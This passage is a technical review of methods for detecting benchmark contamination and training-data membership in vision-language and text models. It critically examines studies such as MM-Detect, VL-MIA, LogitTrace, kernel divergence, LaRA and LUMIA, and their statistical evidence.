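Other methods hide a word and ask the model to fill it in. A text-only model that completes "A man rides a ___ through the woods" with "bike" may have memorised the sentence, but a multimodal model can get the word from the picture. LLaVA-1.5-13B filled in the exact word for 24% of COCO captions and 22% of captions from NoCaps, another captioning benchmark. Another approach compares a model's output with the benchmark's own text. A photograph has many correct descriptions, so a model trained on one caption can still write a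 different one. The matching method that Song and colleagues tried gave a contamination rate of 0% on both caption sets.

These measurements are weak evidence because they cover only one model and 100 examples per dataset. Nobody knew which examples the model had trained on, so the 0% could even be correct. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*. They deliberately trained models on benchmarks and then ran text methods on them. One method tests whether a model finds a benchmark's original order more probable than shuffled versions, and a small p-value suggests contamination. On RealWorldQA, a benchmark of questions about everyday photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a p-value of 0.93 both before and after training on the benchmark, so the test missed the contamination. On MMStar, Qwen2-VL-7B had a p-value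 of 0.006 before the deliberate training, which is a false alarm if the model was clean.

### Scoring an image that has no correct next token

Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models*, found a way to score images without a correct next token. Their method, released with a benchmark called VL-MIA, works as follows:

1. Give the model the image and the instruction "Describe this image in detail", and record the description it generates.
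2. Feed the image, the instruction and that description back to the model as one sequence.
3. Record the next-token probabilities at every position, and divide them into an image segment, an instruction segment and a description segment.
4. Measure how spread out the probabilities are at each position, and average the result over a segment.

The last step measures the model's confidence, whatever the right token may be. The assumption is that a model is more confident after an image it trained on. Li and colleagues use Rényi entropy:

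$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$, and $\alpha$ controls how much the unlikely tokens count. If four tokens have a 25% chance each, the entropy is 1.39 for any $\alpha$. If one token has 97% and three others have 1% each, the entropy is 0.50 with $\alpha = 0.5$ but only 0.06 with $\alpha = 2$. The final score, MaxRényi-K%, averages the K% of positions with the highest entropy, so K = 100 uses the whole segment. A low score suggests a member.

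The instruction segment is informative even though the instruction is the same for every image, because the image comes before it. For LLaVA-1.5, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and K = 100, the AUC was 0.70 on the image segment, 0.73 on the instruction and 0.71 on the description. The members were COCO photographs and the non-members were Flickr photographs from 2024 or later, so these AUCs may partly reflect differences between older and newer photographs. When the non-members were instead AI-generated images based on the members' captions, the AUC for the image segment was 0.42 with K = 100 and 0.62 with K = 10. A user who didn't know which images were members couldn't tell which value of K to use.

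Perplexity can still be computed on the text segments, but it gave inconsistent results. On the Flickr test, its AUC for LLaVA was 0.67 on the description and 0.38 on the instruction, so the instruction was less predictable after a member image than after a non-member one. Li and colleagues suggest that after the word "Describe" the model tends to start describing a familiar image immediately, which lowers the probability it assigns to the rest of the instruction.

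They also tested for training text, using a black image and no instruction. For 64-word answers from LLaVA's instruction tuning, perplexity had an AUC of 0.99. For text of the same length from the language model's original pre-training, the AUC was 0.51. Part of the gap may arise because the non-members in the instruction-tuning test were answers written by GPT-4, which might be recognisable by their style. But the result for pre-training text is discouraging, because unimodal contamination occurs at that stage.

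Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Image Corruption-Inspired Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models*, avoid next-token probabilities altogether. They blur an image and compare its vectors before and after:

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(e_i, e_i')$$

where $e_i$ and $e_i'$ are the projector's outputs for patch $i$ of the original and the blurred image. The idea is that a model which has memorised an image will represent it similarly even when some detail is missing. On the same Flickr data, members did tend to have higher similarity. It is unclear what this measures, though. LLaVA-1.5's own training updates the projector and the language model, so of the two parts that produce these vectors, only the small projector could have memorised anything at that stage. The difference might also come from the encoder's earlier training or from the photographs themselves.

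### Text methods on questions with images

Perhaps an investigator could ignore the image positions and score only the words, since benchmark questions contain plenty of text. *Lost in Modality* (Tong, Sun and Nguyen, 2025) tested six text methods this way on four small models from the DeepSeek-VL and InternVL families. For members (examples in the models' training data), it used ScienceQA training questions, which the models' developers had reported using, directly or through an earlier model's data. It scored each question once with its image and once with the image masked.

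When the non-members were ScienceQA test questions, all 48 AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.53, so every method did about as well as guessing, with or without the image.

The AUCs varied far more when the non-members came from AI2D, a different set of science questions about diagrams. Without images, some methods appeared to work. Min-K%, which averages the log-probabilities of a text's least likely tokens, had an AUC of 0.72 on DeepSeek-VL without the images and 0.41 with them. Adding the images lowered 21 of the 24 AUCs.

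Many of these AUCs are well below 0.5, whereas they would be near 0.5 if the images only masked the membership signal, as Tong and colleagues describe. On InternVL-1.5, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.29 with images. Reversing that score would give 0.71, so the images had changed the direction of the difference between the two sets. An investigator could hardly use this, because they would have to choose the direction in advance. Since the methods could not separate training questions from test questions within ScienceQA, the AI2D results probably reflect how the two benchmarks differ in wording and pictures.

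Tong and colleagues offer another explanation for the results near 0.5. Some ScienceQA test questions may have leaked into pre-training, in which case some of the "non-members" were really members. Even a perfect detector would then score poorly, so their experiment can't show whether the method failed or the labels were wrong.

### MM-Detect on twelve models

MM-Detect has two tests: the option-shuffling test described earlier, which always moves the correct option, and a similar test for captions. For the caption test, Song and colleagues translate a caption from English into Chinese and back, hide one randomly chosen keyword in each version, and ask the model to fill it in given the image. The image should help about equally with both versions, so a model that does better on the original wording may have memorised it.

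$\Delta$ is accuracy after the change minus accuracy before it, so a negative value suggests contamination. $\Phi$ is the share of items that went from right to wrong, and is meant to reveal leaks of individual items.

$\Delta$ moved in the expected direction in models contaminated on purpose. Besides the ScienceQA experiment described earlier, they added 1,000 NoCaps examples to LLaVA's training data. When they reworded the captions, the clean model's score fell by 0.9 points and the contaminated models' scores fell by 3.4 to 6.1. Larger leaks produced larger falls. They used these runs to set thresholds for minor, partial and severe leakage, starting at a fall of 0.2 points for multiple-choice questions and 1.1 for captions.

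They then tested nine open models and three commercial ones on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Models past the "minor" threshold | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA, training questions | 5 of 12 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −5.3 | Qwen-VL-Chat, +2.5 |
| ScienceQA, test questions | 5 of 12 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −2.4 | Yi-VL-6B, +1.8 |
| MMStar | 3 of 12 | Fuyu-8B, −1.2 | Yi-VL-6B, +5.2 |
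| COCO captions | 7 of 12 | GPT-4o, −3.7 | VILA1.5-3B, +1.4 |
| NoCaps | 7 of 12 | Idefics2-8B, −5.1 | VILA1.5-3B, +1.4 |
| Vintage captions | 4 of 12 | Phi-3-vision, −5.7 | GPT-4o, +2.1 |

Song and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion than their results support, namely that contamination is widespread and that commercial models have more of it. LLaVA-1.5-7B got 10.5% of ScienceQA test questions wrong only after shuffling, but it got 11.8% right only after shuffling. If those changes were due to chance, $\Delta$ would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, and a model with no memory of the questions would cross the 0.2-point threshold more than 40% of the time.

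Shuffling the answer options lowered Claude's score on 2,000 ScienceQA training questions by 5.3 points. This drop is too large to be chance, and rewording the prompt barely changed it. But shuffling raised Yi-VL's score on MMStar by 5.2 points, which contamination doesn't explain. A preference for certain option positions could explain the rise, and the same kind of preference might have lowered Claude's score. The other two commercial models' scores on ScienceQA changed by less than a point.

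Two other results suggest caution. Song and colleagues included Vintage, a recent set of captioned artworks, for comparison because it was less likely to have leaked, yet it produced two of the three "severe" results on captions. InternVL2-8B, whose fine-tuning data included ScienceQA, lost only 0.3 points on the training questions. It answered 94% of them correctly in the original order, so it may have learned them well enough for the order not to matter. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their test can miss contamination in a model that generalises this well.

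### Tracing the leak to a training stage

Song and colleagues looked for unimodal contamination by giving MMStar questions, without the images, to the language models on which the multimodal models were built. These questions are supposed to require the image. To discourage guessing, they told the models to reply "I don't know" when unsure. LLaMA2-7B, which they list as the language model behind LLaVA-1.5 and VILA, still answered 25.6% correctly. The other five models scored between 3.4% and 13.2%.

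A model that answers correctly without the image may have seen the question in its text-only training data, but it may also have guessed. LLaMA2-7B declined only 238 of 1,000 questions and answered about a third of the rest correctly, whereas guessing among four options would get a quarter right. The difference is probably not due to chance, but some of it may come from common sense, since a model can often rule out an implausible option.

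They also claim that language models that score higher on this test lead to multimodal models with higher $\Phi$. The evidence is six pairs of numbers with a correlation of about 0.41, which could easily occur by chance. Qwen-7B scored about half as high as LLaMA2-7B, but its multimodal version had the higher $\Phi$.

For cross-modal contamination, MM-Detect compared the published sources of each model's training data with those of each benchmark. This established direct use in a few cases, such as Qwen-VL-Chat, which trained on COCO captions and whose score fell by 1.9 points when the captions were reworded. Many other cases are only "potential" overlaps, such as two datasets that both took photographs from Flickr. GPT-4o had the largest fall on COCO, 3.7 points, but its training data is not public. MM-Detect therefore established that a leak can come from either stage, but it can't reliably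 identify which stage caused a particular model's result.

### Changing the picture so that the answer changes

Shuffling the answer options doesn't change the photograph, so a model that has linked the photograph to "35" can still choose "35" from the reordered list. Park and colleagues instead change the photograph in the speed-limit question so that the sign reads 45 and the rest of the scene looks much the same. A model that can read the sign should get both versions right, but one that has memorised the original may still answer 35.

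To make each new image, they first pick a different option at random as the new correct answer. GPT-4o then uses the original question and both the old and new answers to write a detailed caption for a scene in which the new answer would be right. An image generator called Flux produces the picture from this caption, and an add-on called ControlNet makes it follow the outlines of the original. Finally, a person removes any image that doesn't have one clear answer. This left 440 of RealWorldQA's 765 questions and 495 of MMStar's 1,500. Clean models had similar accuracy on the remaining RealWorldQA questions and the full set, but did somewhat better on the remaining MMStar questions than on all of MMStar.

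Park and colleagues set three requirements for a detector:

- Practicality: it needs only the model's answers and no clean model for comparison.
- Reliability: it works however the developer trained the model.
- Consistency: its signal grows with the number of times the model saw the test data, which they count as copies in the data multiplied by passes through it.

To test these, they trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B on each benchmark for one, two or three passes. They tried four training strategies: updating the language model alone, the language model and projector, or all parameters, and LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. They flag a model as contaminated if its accuracy is lower on the changed images than on the originals. Some of the RealWorldQA results are:

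| Model and training | Original images | Changed images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, no benchmark training | 52.0% | 56.4% | +4.3 |
| LLaVA, LoRA, one pass | 62.7% | 51.4% | −11.4 |
| LLaVA, LoRA, three passes | 79.5% | 44.8% | −34.8 |
| LLaVA, language model and projector, one pass | 56.4% | 53.0% | −3.4 |
| Qwen2-VL, no benchmark training | 70.5% | 71.4% | +0.9 |
| Qwen2-VL, all parameters, one pass | 74.8% | 39.1% | −35.7 |
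| Qwen2-VL, all parameters, three passes | 87.5% | 40.5% | −47.0 |

The paper reports a fall for every deliberately contaminated model, including a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA and models trained on paraphrased questions. Training on a six-benchmark mixture that was 6.7% RealWorldQA also produced falls. This is much stronger evidence than MM-Detect's, because the effects are larger and the contamination is known. The results are less consistent than the paper claims. For Qwen2-VL with all parameters trained, the fall was smaller after two passes (32.3 points) than after one.

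The changed images are sometimes much easier than the originals, so a threshold of zero can miss contamination. On MMStar, clean LLaVA's accuracy rose from 37.8% on the originals to 69.3% on the changed images. A contaminated model could gain 20 points on the originals and still avoid detection if it stayed as accurate on the changed images. The tested models became less accurate on them, and LLaVA scored only 44.2% after one pass with LoRA.

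Memorised answers could cause this drop in performance, but so could general damage from training repeatedly on a few hundred questions. To separate the two, one could train a model for just as long on an unrelated benchmark and check whether it also does worse on the changed images. One could also count how often the wrong answers are the ones that were correct for the original images.

Light contamination is harder to detect. Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA into LLaVA's 665,000 training examples and trained for one pass. The model's accuracy was 51.8% on the original images and 50.0% on the changed ones. They count this as a detection, but the difference is eight questions out of 440, which could easily be chance. The model also scored no higher on the originals than the clean model, which got 52.0%, so under the definition based on inflated scores there was no contamination to detect.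 The 1.8-point drop looks more meaningful next to the clean model's 4.3-point rise, but using that comparison would violate their practicality requirement.

The method also can't determine how a question leaked, because a model would output 35 for the new sign whether it had memorised the question and answer as text or memorised the photograph. The method works only on questions that require the image, since changing the picture doesn't change the answer to other questions.

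### Where earlier methods failed

Park and colleagues ran several earlier tests on the same models. One of them, choice confusion, replaces the wrong options with correct answers to unrelated questions, which should make a question easier, and flags a model whose accuracy falls. On MMStar, it missed all six contaminated LLaVA models in the main comparison. Those models gained 1 to 21 points, compared with 34 for the clean one, but seeing that difference requires a clean model for comparison.

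CircularEval rotates the options and counts a question as correct only if the model gets every rotation right. It did not flag the LLaVA models trained with LoRA for two and three passes. One of those results is doubtful because the reported accuracy was higher with rotation (55.6%) than without (54.3%), which should be impossible if the original order is one of the rotations.

Another test removes the image and checks whether the model does better than a clean one. After LoRA training on MMStar questions with their images, LLaVA's text-only accuracy on the benchmark rose from 19.4% to between 26.7% and 30.5%, but it fell to 8.7% after three passes with a different strategy. A multimodal model that answers without the image may therefore have cross-modal contamination, so a test for unimodal contamination has to use the language model from before multimodal training, as Song and colleagues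 did.

Park and colleagues also rate MM-Detect's option shuffling as failing all three requirements. They report no scores for it in their main comparisons, so it is hard to judge how badly it failed.

### Models with known contamination

Deliberately contaminating a model also gives researchers examples they know were or weren't in its training data, which activation-based detectors need for training and testing. Public benchmarks can't reliably provide such examples, as the doubt about ScienceQA's test questions shows.

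Comparing the activations of a contaminated model with those of a clean one isn't enough to test a detector, because further training can change a model's activations on every input, including inputs it never trained on. A detector could separate the two models perfectly just by detecting the extra training. A better design is to split a benchmark at random, train on one half, and test whether the detector can tell the halves apart within the same model. Apart from the exposure, the halves then differ only by chance. Li and colleagues built two datasets for this purpose, one of random grids of shapes and the other of random grids of letters and digits, though these pictures are far simpler than photographs.

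Tests of a detector should also use a realistic number of exposures. A detector may do very well on a model trained for three passes over a small benchmark and still miss a question that appeared once among 665,000 training examples.

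## Do activations record that a model was trained on an example?

Training on an example changes a model's weights, and the weights determine its activations, so exposure nearly always leaves some trace. It is less clear whether anyone can find that trace, because one exposure changes billions of weights very slightly and later training changes them again. An investigator who has only the finished model also can't see what its activations would have been without the exposure. Researchers have tried several substitutes for this comparison, mostly on text-only models, where the methods began. Their results depend heavily on how they obtained examples known to be in the training data.

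### A probe trained on a copy of the model

The obvious approach is to train a probe on the activations of members and non-members, but an outsider rarely knows which examples are which. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, got around this by making their own members:

1. Collect 100 or 200 texts that the model cannot have trained on, either because they appeared after its release or because ChatGPT wrote them in the style of the benchmark.
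2. Pick half of them at random as members, and fine-tune a copy of the model on that half alone, for two passes.
3. Run both halves through the copy, record the last token's activation at one layer, and train a linear probe to tell the halves apart.
4. Run the text in question through the original model and apply the probe to its activation.

The random split follows the design recommended earlier. The fourth step is riskier because the copy trained on its members last and in a single batch, whereas the original model may have trained on a text once, early on, among billions of others. The probe works only if both kinds of exposure move activations in roughly the same direction.

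Liu and colleagues put each text inside a prompt to judge whether the statement is correct, hoping the last token would better capture whether the text was in the training data. On one model, this raised the AUC from 0.543 to 0.592.

Liu and colleagues mainly tested the probe on WikiMIA, a set of short Wikipedia passages in which the members are older than the non-members. On Pythia-2.8B, a text model with 2.8 billion parameters, the probe had an AUC of 0.698. The best output-based method, which compares the text's perplexity under the model with its perplexity under a smaller model, had an AUC of 0.655. On a harder benchmark of scientific abstracts that they built, the probe's best AUC was 0.603. The probe did better on computer science (0.673) than on mathematics (0.574).

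The advantage mostly disappears at a low false positive rate. At 5%, the probe trained on real texts detected 16.7% of the WikiMIA members on Pythia, while a method that only compares perplexity with how well the text compresses detected 17.3%. On the abstracts, the probes detected between 6.8% and 8.6% of members, compared with 5% for guessing.

Both benchmarks pair older members with newer non-members, so a probe could reach an AUC above 0.5 by detecting the date of the text. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in another test, which used a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Oren and colleagues had trained with known benchmark questions planted in its pre-training data. The data contained one copy of each planted question from PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, and two copies of each from CommonsenseQA. The non-members came from the same two benchmarks. The probe's AUC was 0.540 on PubMedQA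 and 0.519 on CommonsenseQA.

With about 800 test examples of each kind, random guessing would score between 0.47 and 0.53 about 95% of the time. The PubMedQA result is therefore probably real but tiny, and the CommonsenseQA result is indistinguishable from guessing, even though the model had trained on those questions twice. No output-based method scored above 0.530 on either dataset. These are the most relevant results for benchmark contamination, since a leaked question may well appear in the training data only once or twice.

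The probes also transferred poorly in one direction. On TinyLLaMA, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, a probe trained for the abstracts had an AUC of 0.732 on WikiMIA, almost matching the 0.743 of a probe trained for WikiMIA. But the probe trained for WikiMIA had an AUC of only 0.518 on the abstracts. An investigator would therefore need new training texts and a new copy of the model for each kind of benchmark.

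### When the answer forms

A second idea is that a model which has memorised a maths problem may settle on the answer at an earlier layer than one that has to work it out. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogitTrace*, measure this with a technique called the logit lens. A model normally converts only its final-layer vector into token probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion at every layer:

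$$p^{l} = \mathrm{softmax}(h^{l} W)$$

where $W$ is the matrix that the model uses for its output. He and colleagues take the position where the answer begins, keep only the probabilities of the ten digits, and rescale them to add up to 1. They then compute the entropy at each layer:

$$H^{l} = -\sum_{d=0}^{9} p^{l}(d)\log p^{l}(d)$$

If every digit has a probability of 10%, the entropy is 2.30. If one digit has 91% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.50. A model whose entropy drops from 2.30 to 0.50 at layer 10 has put most of its probability on one digit 15 layers earlier than a model whose entropy drops at layer 25.

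For each layer, the detector gets 24 numbers: the ten digit probabilities, the entropy, the largest probability, and the change in each of these from the previous layer. A small convolutional network, which can pick up patterns across neighbouring layers, then classifies the problem as contaminated or clean.

The contaminated examples came from Math500 and from the 1983 to 2024 papers of AIME, an American mathematics competition. He and colleagues gave each model part of a problem's text and kept the problems that it completed word for word. The clean examples came from AIME 2025, Minerva Math and LiveMathBench, which they say appeared after the models. The two groups therefore differ in source and date as well as in whether the model trained on them. The contaminated group also leaves out any problems that a model trained on but can't complete word for word, and there may be many of these.

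On four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, LogitTrace had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the original problems, 0.92 to 0.96 after GPT-4o-mini reworded them, and 0.84 to 0.93 after translation into French. Good performance on reworded problems would be an advantage over tests of exact recall. On Qwen-2.5-7B, LogitTrace detected 63.1% of the reworded contaminated problems with a false positive rate of 2.2%, while the word-for-word completion test detected 16.7%. The completion test detected 100% of the problems in their original wording, but only because He and colleagues had used the same criterion to select them.

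That criterion is also imprecise, since it flagged 8.7% to 14.4% of the clean problems. Either the models had trained on some of them after all, or the end of a maths problem is sometimes easy to guess.

He and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they controlled the exposure. They trained the detector once and left it fixed. Then they fine-tuned a model on a set of target problems for 32 passes using LoRA, the method described earlier that trains small added matrices, and applied the detector to the same problems again. Larger matrices let the model fit the problems more closely:

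| Model | Completed word for word | Flagged as contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 27.2% | 14.9% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 58.9% | 38.0% |
| LoRA, rank 512 | 78.5% | 45.1% |

Every row uses the same problems, so differences between datasets can't explain the rise. This makes the rise better evidence than the AUCs above. However, the rates cover only problems the model had trained on, so the rise may partly reflect the general effects of further training described earlier.

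The last row also seems inconsistent with the main test, where the detector caught between 87% and 96% of the problems that a model could complete word for word. In the last row, the model could complete 78.5% of the problems, but the detector flagged only 45.1%, so it caught at most 57% of those the model had memorised. LoRA may leave a different trace from ordinary training, or part of the detector's success in the main test may have come from differences between the old and new problem sets.

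An easy question may produce the same pattern as a memorised one. When He and colleagues applied the detector to the mathematics questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, it labelled 94.9% of them as seen. The model's accuracy was 33 percentage points higher on those than on the rest. He and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the detector picks up familiarity with the benchmark, but easy questions could also produce it, because a model would be expected to settle on their answers early and get them right.

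The idea of early commitment also explains only part of the detector's performance. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the detector's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of contaminated problems caught, was 0.69 using the first third of the layers and 0.95 using all of them.

### Fine-tuning the model and measuring what moves

In *How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?*, Choi, Khanov and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a model on the benchmark and measure how much its activations change, whereas the methods so far examine the model without changing it. A model that has already trained on the benchmark should have less to learn from it, so its activations should change less.

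Their kernel divergence score compares the distances between examples before and after fine-tuning. Let $z_i$ be the final-layer vector for example $i$, scaled to length 1. The similarity of two examples is

$$\Phi_{ij} = \exp\left(-\gamma\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2\right)$$

which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly it falls. If $\Phi'$ is the same quantity after fine-tuning, the score is

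$$S = -\frac{1}{E}\sum_{i,j}\left|\Phi_{ij}\log\frac{\Phi_{ij}}{\Phi'_{ij}}\right|, \qquad E = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\Phi_{ij}}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, each pair contributes its original similarity multiplied by the change in its squared distance. If the squared distance goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the contribution is 0.61 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it goes from 1.5 to 1.9, the contribution is 0.22 × 0.4 = 0.09, which is smaller because the two examples started out less similar. The minus sign means that a higher score indicates more contamination.

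The score applies to a whole dataset and can't identify which examples leaked. To test it, Choi and colleagues made 21 mixtures of members and non-members, with the share of members ranging from 0% to 100%, and checked whether the score rose with that share. On WikiMIA, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the rank correlation was 0.999, where 1 means the score put all the mixtures in the right order. On two other benchmarks it was 0.997 and 0.975.

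These numbers are far higher than the AUCs of Liu and colleagues, but they come from a much easier task. Each WikiMIA mixture contained 700 texts, and averaging over them removes most of the noise. If scores follow a bell curve, a method with an AUC of 0.64 on single texts would, when averaged over 700, have a correlation of about 0.97 with the share of members. The published results are consistent with this. On WikiMIA, Liu and colleagues found an AUC of 0.639 for a method based on the model's loss (the logarithm of perplexity), and Choi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.933 for average perplexity, though with a different model. Across Choi and colleagues' three benchmarks, the correlation averaged 0.966 for perplexity and 0.990 for the kernel divergence score.

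WikiMIA and the other two benchmarks also separate members from non-members by date. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the test on six parts of the Pile, a public collection of training text. They used its training split as members and its validation split as non-members, so the two should have similar dates and topics. The rank correlation averaged 0.944 and ranged from 0.891 for Wikipedia to 1.000 for Enron emails and StackExchange.

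This is some of the best evidence that activations carry information about exposure. In all six parts, the score rose with the share of members. Different mixtures can share many texts, so an accidental difference between the two splits could also make the score rise or fall steadily. But the direction would then be random, and the score would rise in all six parts only about once in 64 times. The main results don't give the correlation for perplexity on these splits, so it is hard to tell how much the activations add beyond perplexity.

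Nearly all the information comes from the fine-tuning. When Choi and colleagues used only the similarities before fine-tuning, the correlation on WikiMIA fell from 0.999 to 0.683. The number of fine-tuning passes also matters. One pass worked well, but after four, the linear correlation fell to 0.64 on average and varied widely between runs, although the rank correlation was still 0.983.

The score also has no fixed value that means "clean". Choi and colleagues suggest using it to rank benchmarks by contamination, but their controlled tests vary the share of members within one dataset at a time. A benchmark of very similar questions might get a different score from a varied one even if the model had trained on neither.

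### Contamination from reinforcement learning

Many recent models are trained partly with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates solutions to problems and receives a reward for correct ones. Test questions can leak at this stage too. This training doesn't directly make the text of a question more probable, so perplexity is a less natural measure of exposure. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of exposure in the activations.

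They change the question and leave the model alone. For a maths problem, they generate several similar problems, blank out key information in each, and average the activations over all tokens at every layer. They then compute three measures:

- **Size of the shift.** This is how far the activation moves when the information disappears, compared with the similar problems. If the original moves by 12 and the similar problems move by 8 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, the value is (12 − 8)/2 = 2.
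- **Direction of the shift.** This is the cosine between the original problem's shift and the average shift of the similar problems.
- **Spread under rewording.** They reword the blanked problem several times and measure how far the versions lie from their average, again compared with the similar problems.

The reasoning is that a memorised problem should depend heavily on its exact details but change little when only reworded. Contaminated problems did tend to have larger shifts and less spread. The final score standardises each measure against a set of clean problems, reverses the sign of the spread, and averages over all layers and measures. Gwak and colleagues describe the method as needing no training. It has no classifier to fit, but it does need clean examples, and they chose the sign of each measure after comparing contaminated and clean problems.

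They tested three 7-billion-parameter-class models whose reinforcement learning data is public. For each, the members were 30 olympiad-level problems from that data, and the non-members were the 30 problems of AIME 2026:

| Model | LaRA, AUC | Best output-based method, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| LIMR | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Two output-based methods did better than LaRA on Eurus, although the paper claims that LaRA consistently outperforms such methods. With 30 examples of each kind, the AUC of random guessing has a standard error of about 0.075, so the result on Olmo is no evidence of detection, the result on Eurus is weak evidence, and only the result on LIMR is clearly above chance. The AUC on Eurus also depended heavily on the number of blanks. It was 0.62 with one blank, 0.77 with three and 0.69 with four.

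Gwak and colleagues then continued the reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems that included the 30 members. If the score measures exposure, it should separate the two groups better after more training. On Eurus, the AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.68 after one pass and 0.70 after two. On LIMR, it fell from 0.80 to 0.72, then rose to 0.81. With so few problems, changes of this size could be noise, so the experiment doesn't show whether the score measures exposure. It also can't separate exposure during reinforcement learning from exposure during pre-training, because older olympiad problems may have been in the models' pre-training data.

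Other text methods use different internal features. *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs* (2025) examines the activation states of individual neurons. Gwak and colleagues describe two more methods. *Neural Breadcrumbs* trains a classifier on features of hidden states and attention patterns, and G-Drift measures how representations change after a single targeted weight update. Both need examples labelled as members or non-members of the training set.

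### Probes on images and text

*LUMIA* (Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the earliest study to look for membership in the activations of image-text models. The researchers knew of no earlier results to compare theirs with. They used the 0.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-OneVision, a successor to the LLaVA models described earlier.

They chose it partly because its training data is known. The data combines many existing datasets, several of which have official training, validation and test splits. They used examples from the training splits as members and examples from the other splits as non-members. They took 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each of seven datasets, and built an eighth set by pooling 100 members and 100 non-members from each of the seven.

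For every layer, they averaged the activations over all tokens and trained a small classifier on the result. They call the classifiers linear probes but implement them as multi-layer perceptrons, small neural networks that can also learn curved boundaries. They trained each on 80% of the examples and measured its AUC on the remaining 20%, repeated this three times with different samples, and averaged the results. They trained one set of probes on the layers of the vision encoder and another on those of the language model, which processes the image and text together.

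This design avoids the copied model that Liu and colleagues needed. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues reasonably object that such a copy may not behave like the original. They also object that the copy's members have effectively been trained on twice, but this seems mistaken, because Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on texts that the model had not trained on before. However, *LUMIA*'s probes need hundreds of known members and non-members from the same dataset. An investigator who already had those would often know the answer, so the method is better suited to showing whether training leaves a trace than to auditing an unfamiliar model.

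The paper gives the AUC of the best layer in each case:

| Dataset | 0.5B, vision encoder | 0.5B, language model | 7B, vision encoder | 7B, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (science questions) | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| IconQA (abstract diagrams) | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| A-OKVQA (general knowledge) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
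| MathV360K (mathematics) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| TextCaps (captions) | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Magpie (text only) | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| All seven pooled | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues count an AUC above 0.6 as a success and report that 85.9% of their multimodal results meet this threshold. In their results table, 25 of the 32 values (78%) do.

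The probes' AUC varies much more between datasets than between models. On ScienceQA, it was 0.97 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 0.99 for a model 14 times its size. On TextCaps, it was little better than chance for both models. If the probes detect memory, something about the datasets must make ScienceQA far easier to memorise than TextCaps, such as how varied the questions are or how often the model trained on them. Alternatively, the ScienceQA splits may differ in some way unrelated to memory that a probe can detect.

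The ScienceQA result is also hard to reconcile with Tong and colleagues' near-chance AUCs on training and test questions from the same benchmark. They used output-based methods and other models, and activations may contain information that doesn't appear in the output. Even so, a jump from chance to 0.99 is larger than one would expect from exposure alone, given that Liu and colleagues' text probe had an AUC of at most 0.54 on planted questions.

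*LUMIA*'s own text experiments support the same conclusion. Its probes had an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, where members and non-members differ by date. On PubMed and Hacker News passages from a benchmark without that difference, probes on Pythia-12B, the largest text model tested, had an AUC of about 0.58.

### Image or wording?

Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues conclude that images add information about membership, mainly because Magpie, the only text-only dataset, had the lowest AUCs in the larger model. This is weak evidence, since Magpie differs from the other datasets in more than its lack of images. Comparing the vision encoder with the language model within each dataset is more informative, but the results are mixed. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the encoder had the higher AUC on A-OKVQA, ChartQA and TextCaps, and the language model had the higher AUC on ScienceQA, IconQA and MathV360K.

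TextCaps uses the same prompt for every image, so the wording can't help a probe there. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues suggest that the repeated prompt acts as noise and lowers the AUC, but it may simply provide no information. The language model's AUC exceeds the encoder's by the most on ScienceQA and IconQA, where the questions vary in wording. This suggests that much of what the probes detect on those datasets comes from the questions. Averaging over all tokens dilutes the question, so a probe that read the text positions separately would be a more direct test.

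A vision encoder can carry a trace of exposure to a dataset only if training on that dataset changed its weights. Running the same probe on the encoder from before LLaVA-OneVision's training would show how much of the 0.80 on ScienceQA depends on that training. If the probe also scored 0.80 on that earlier encoder, it would be detecting something about the pictures or about the encoder's earlier training.

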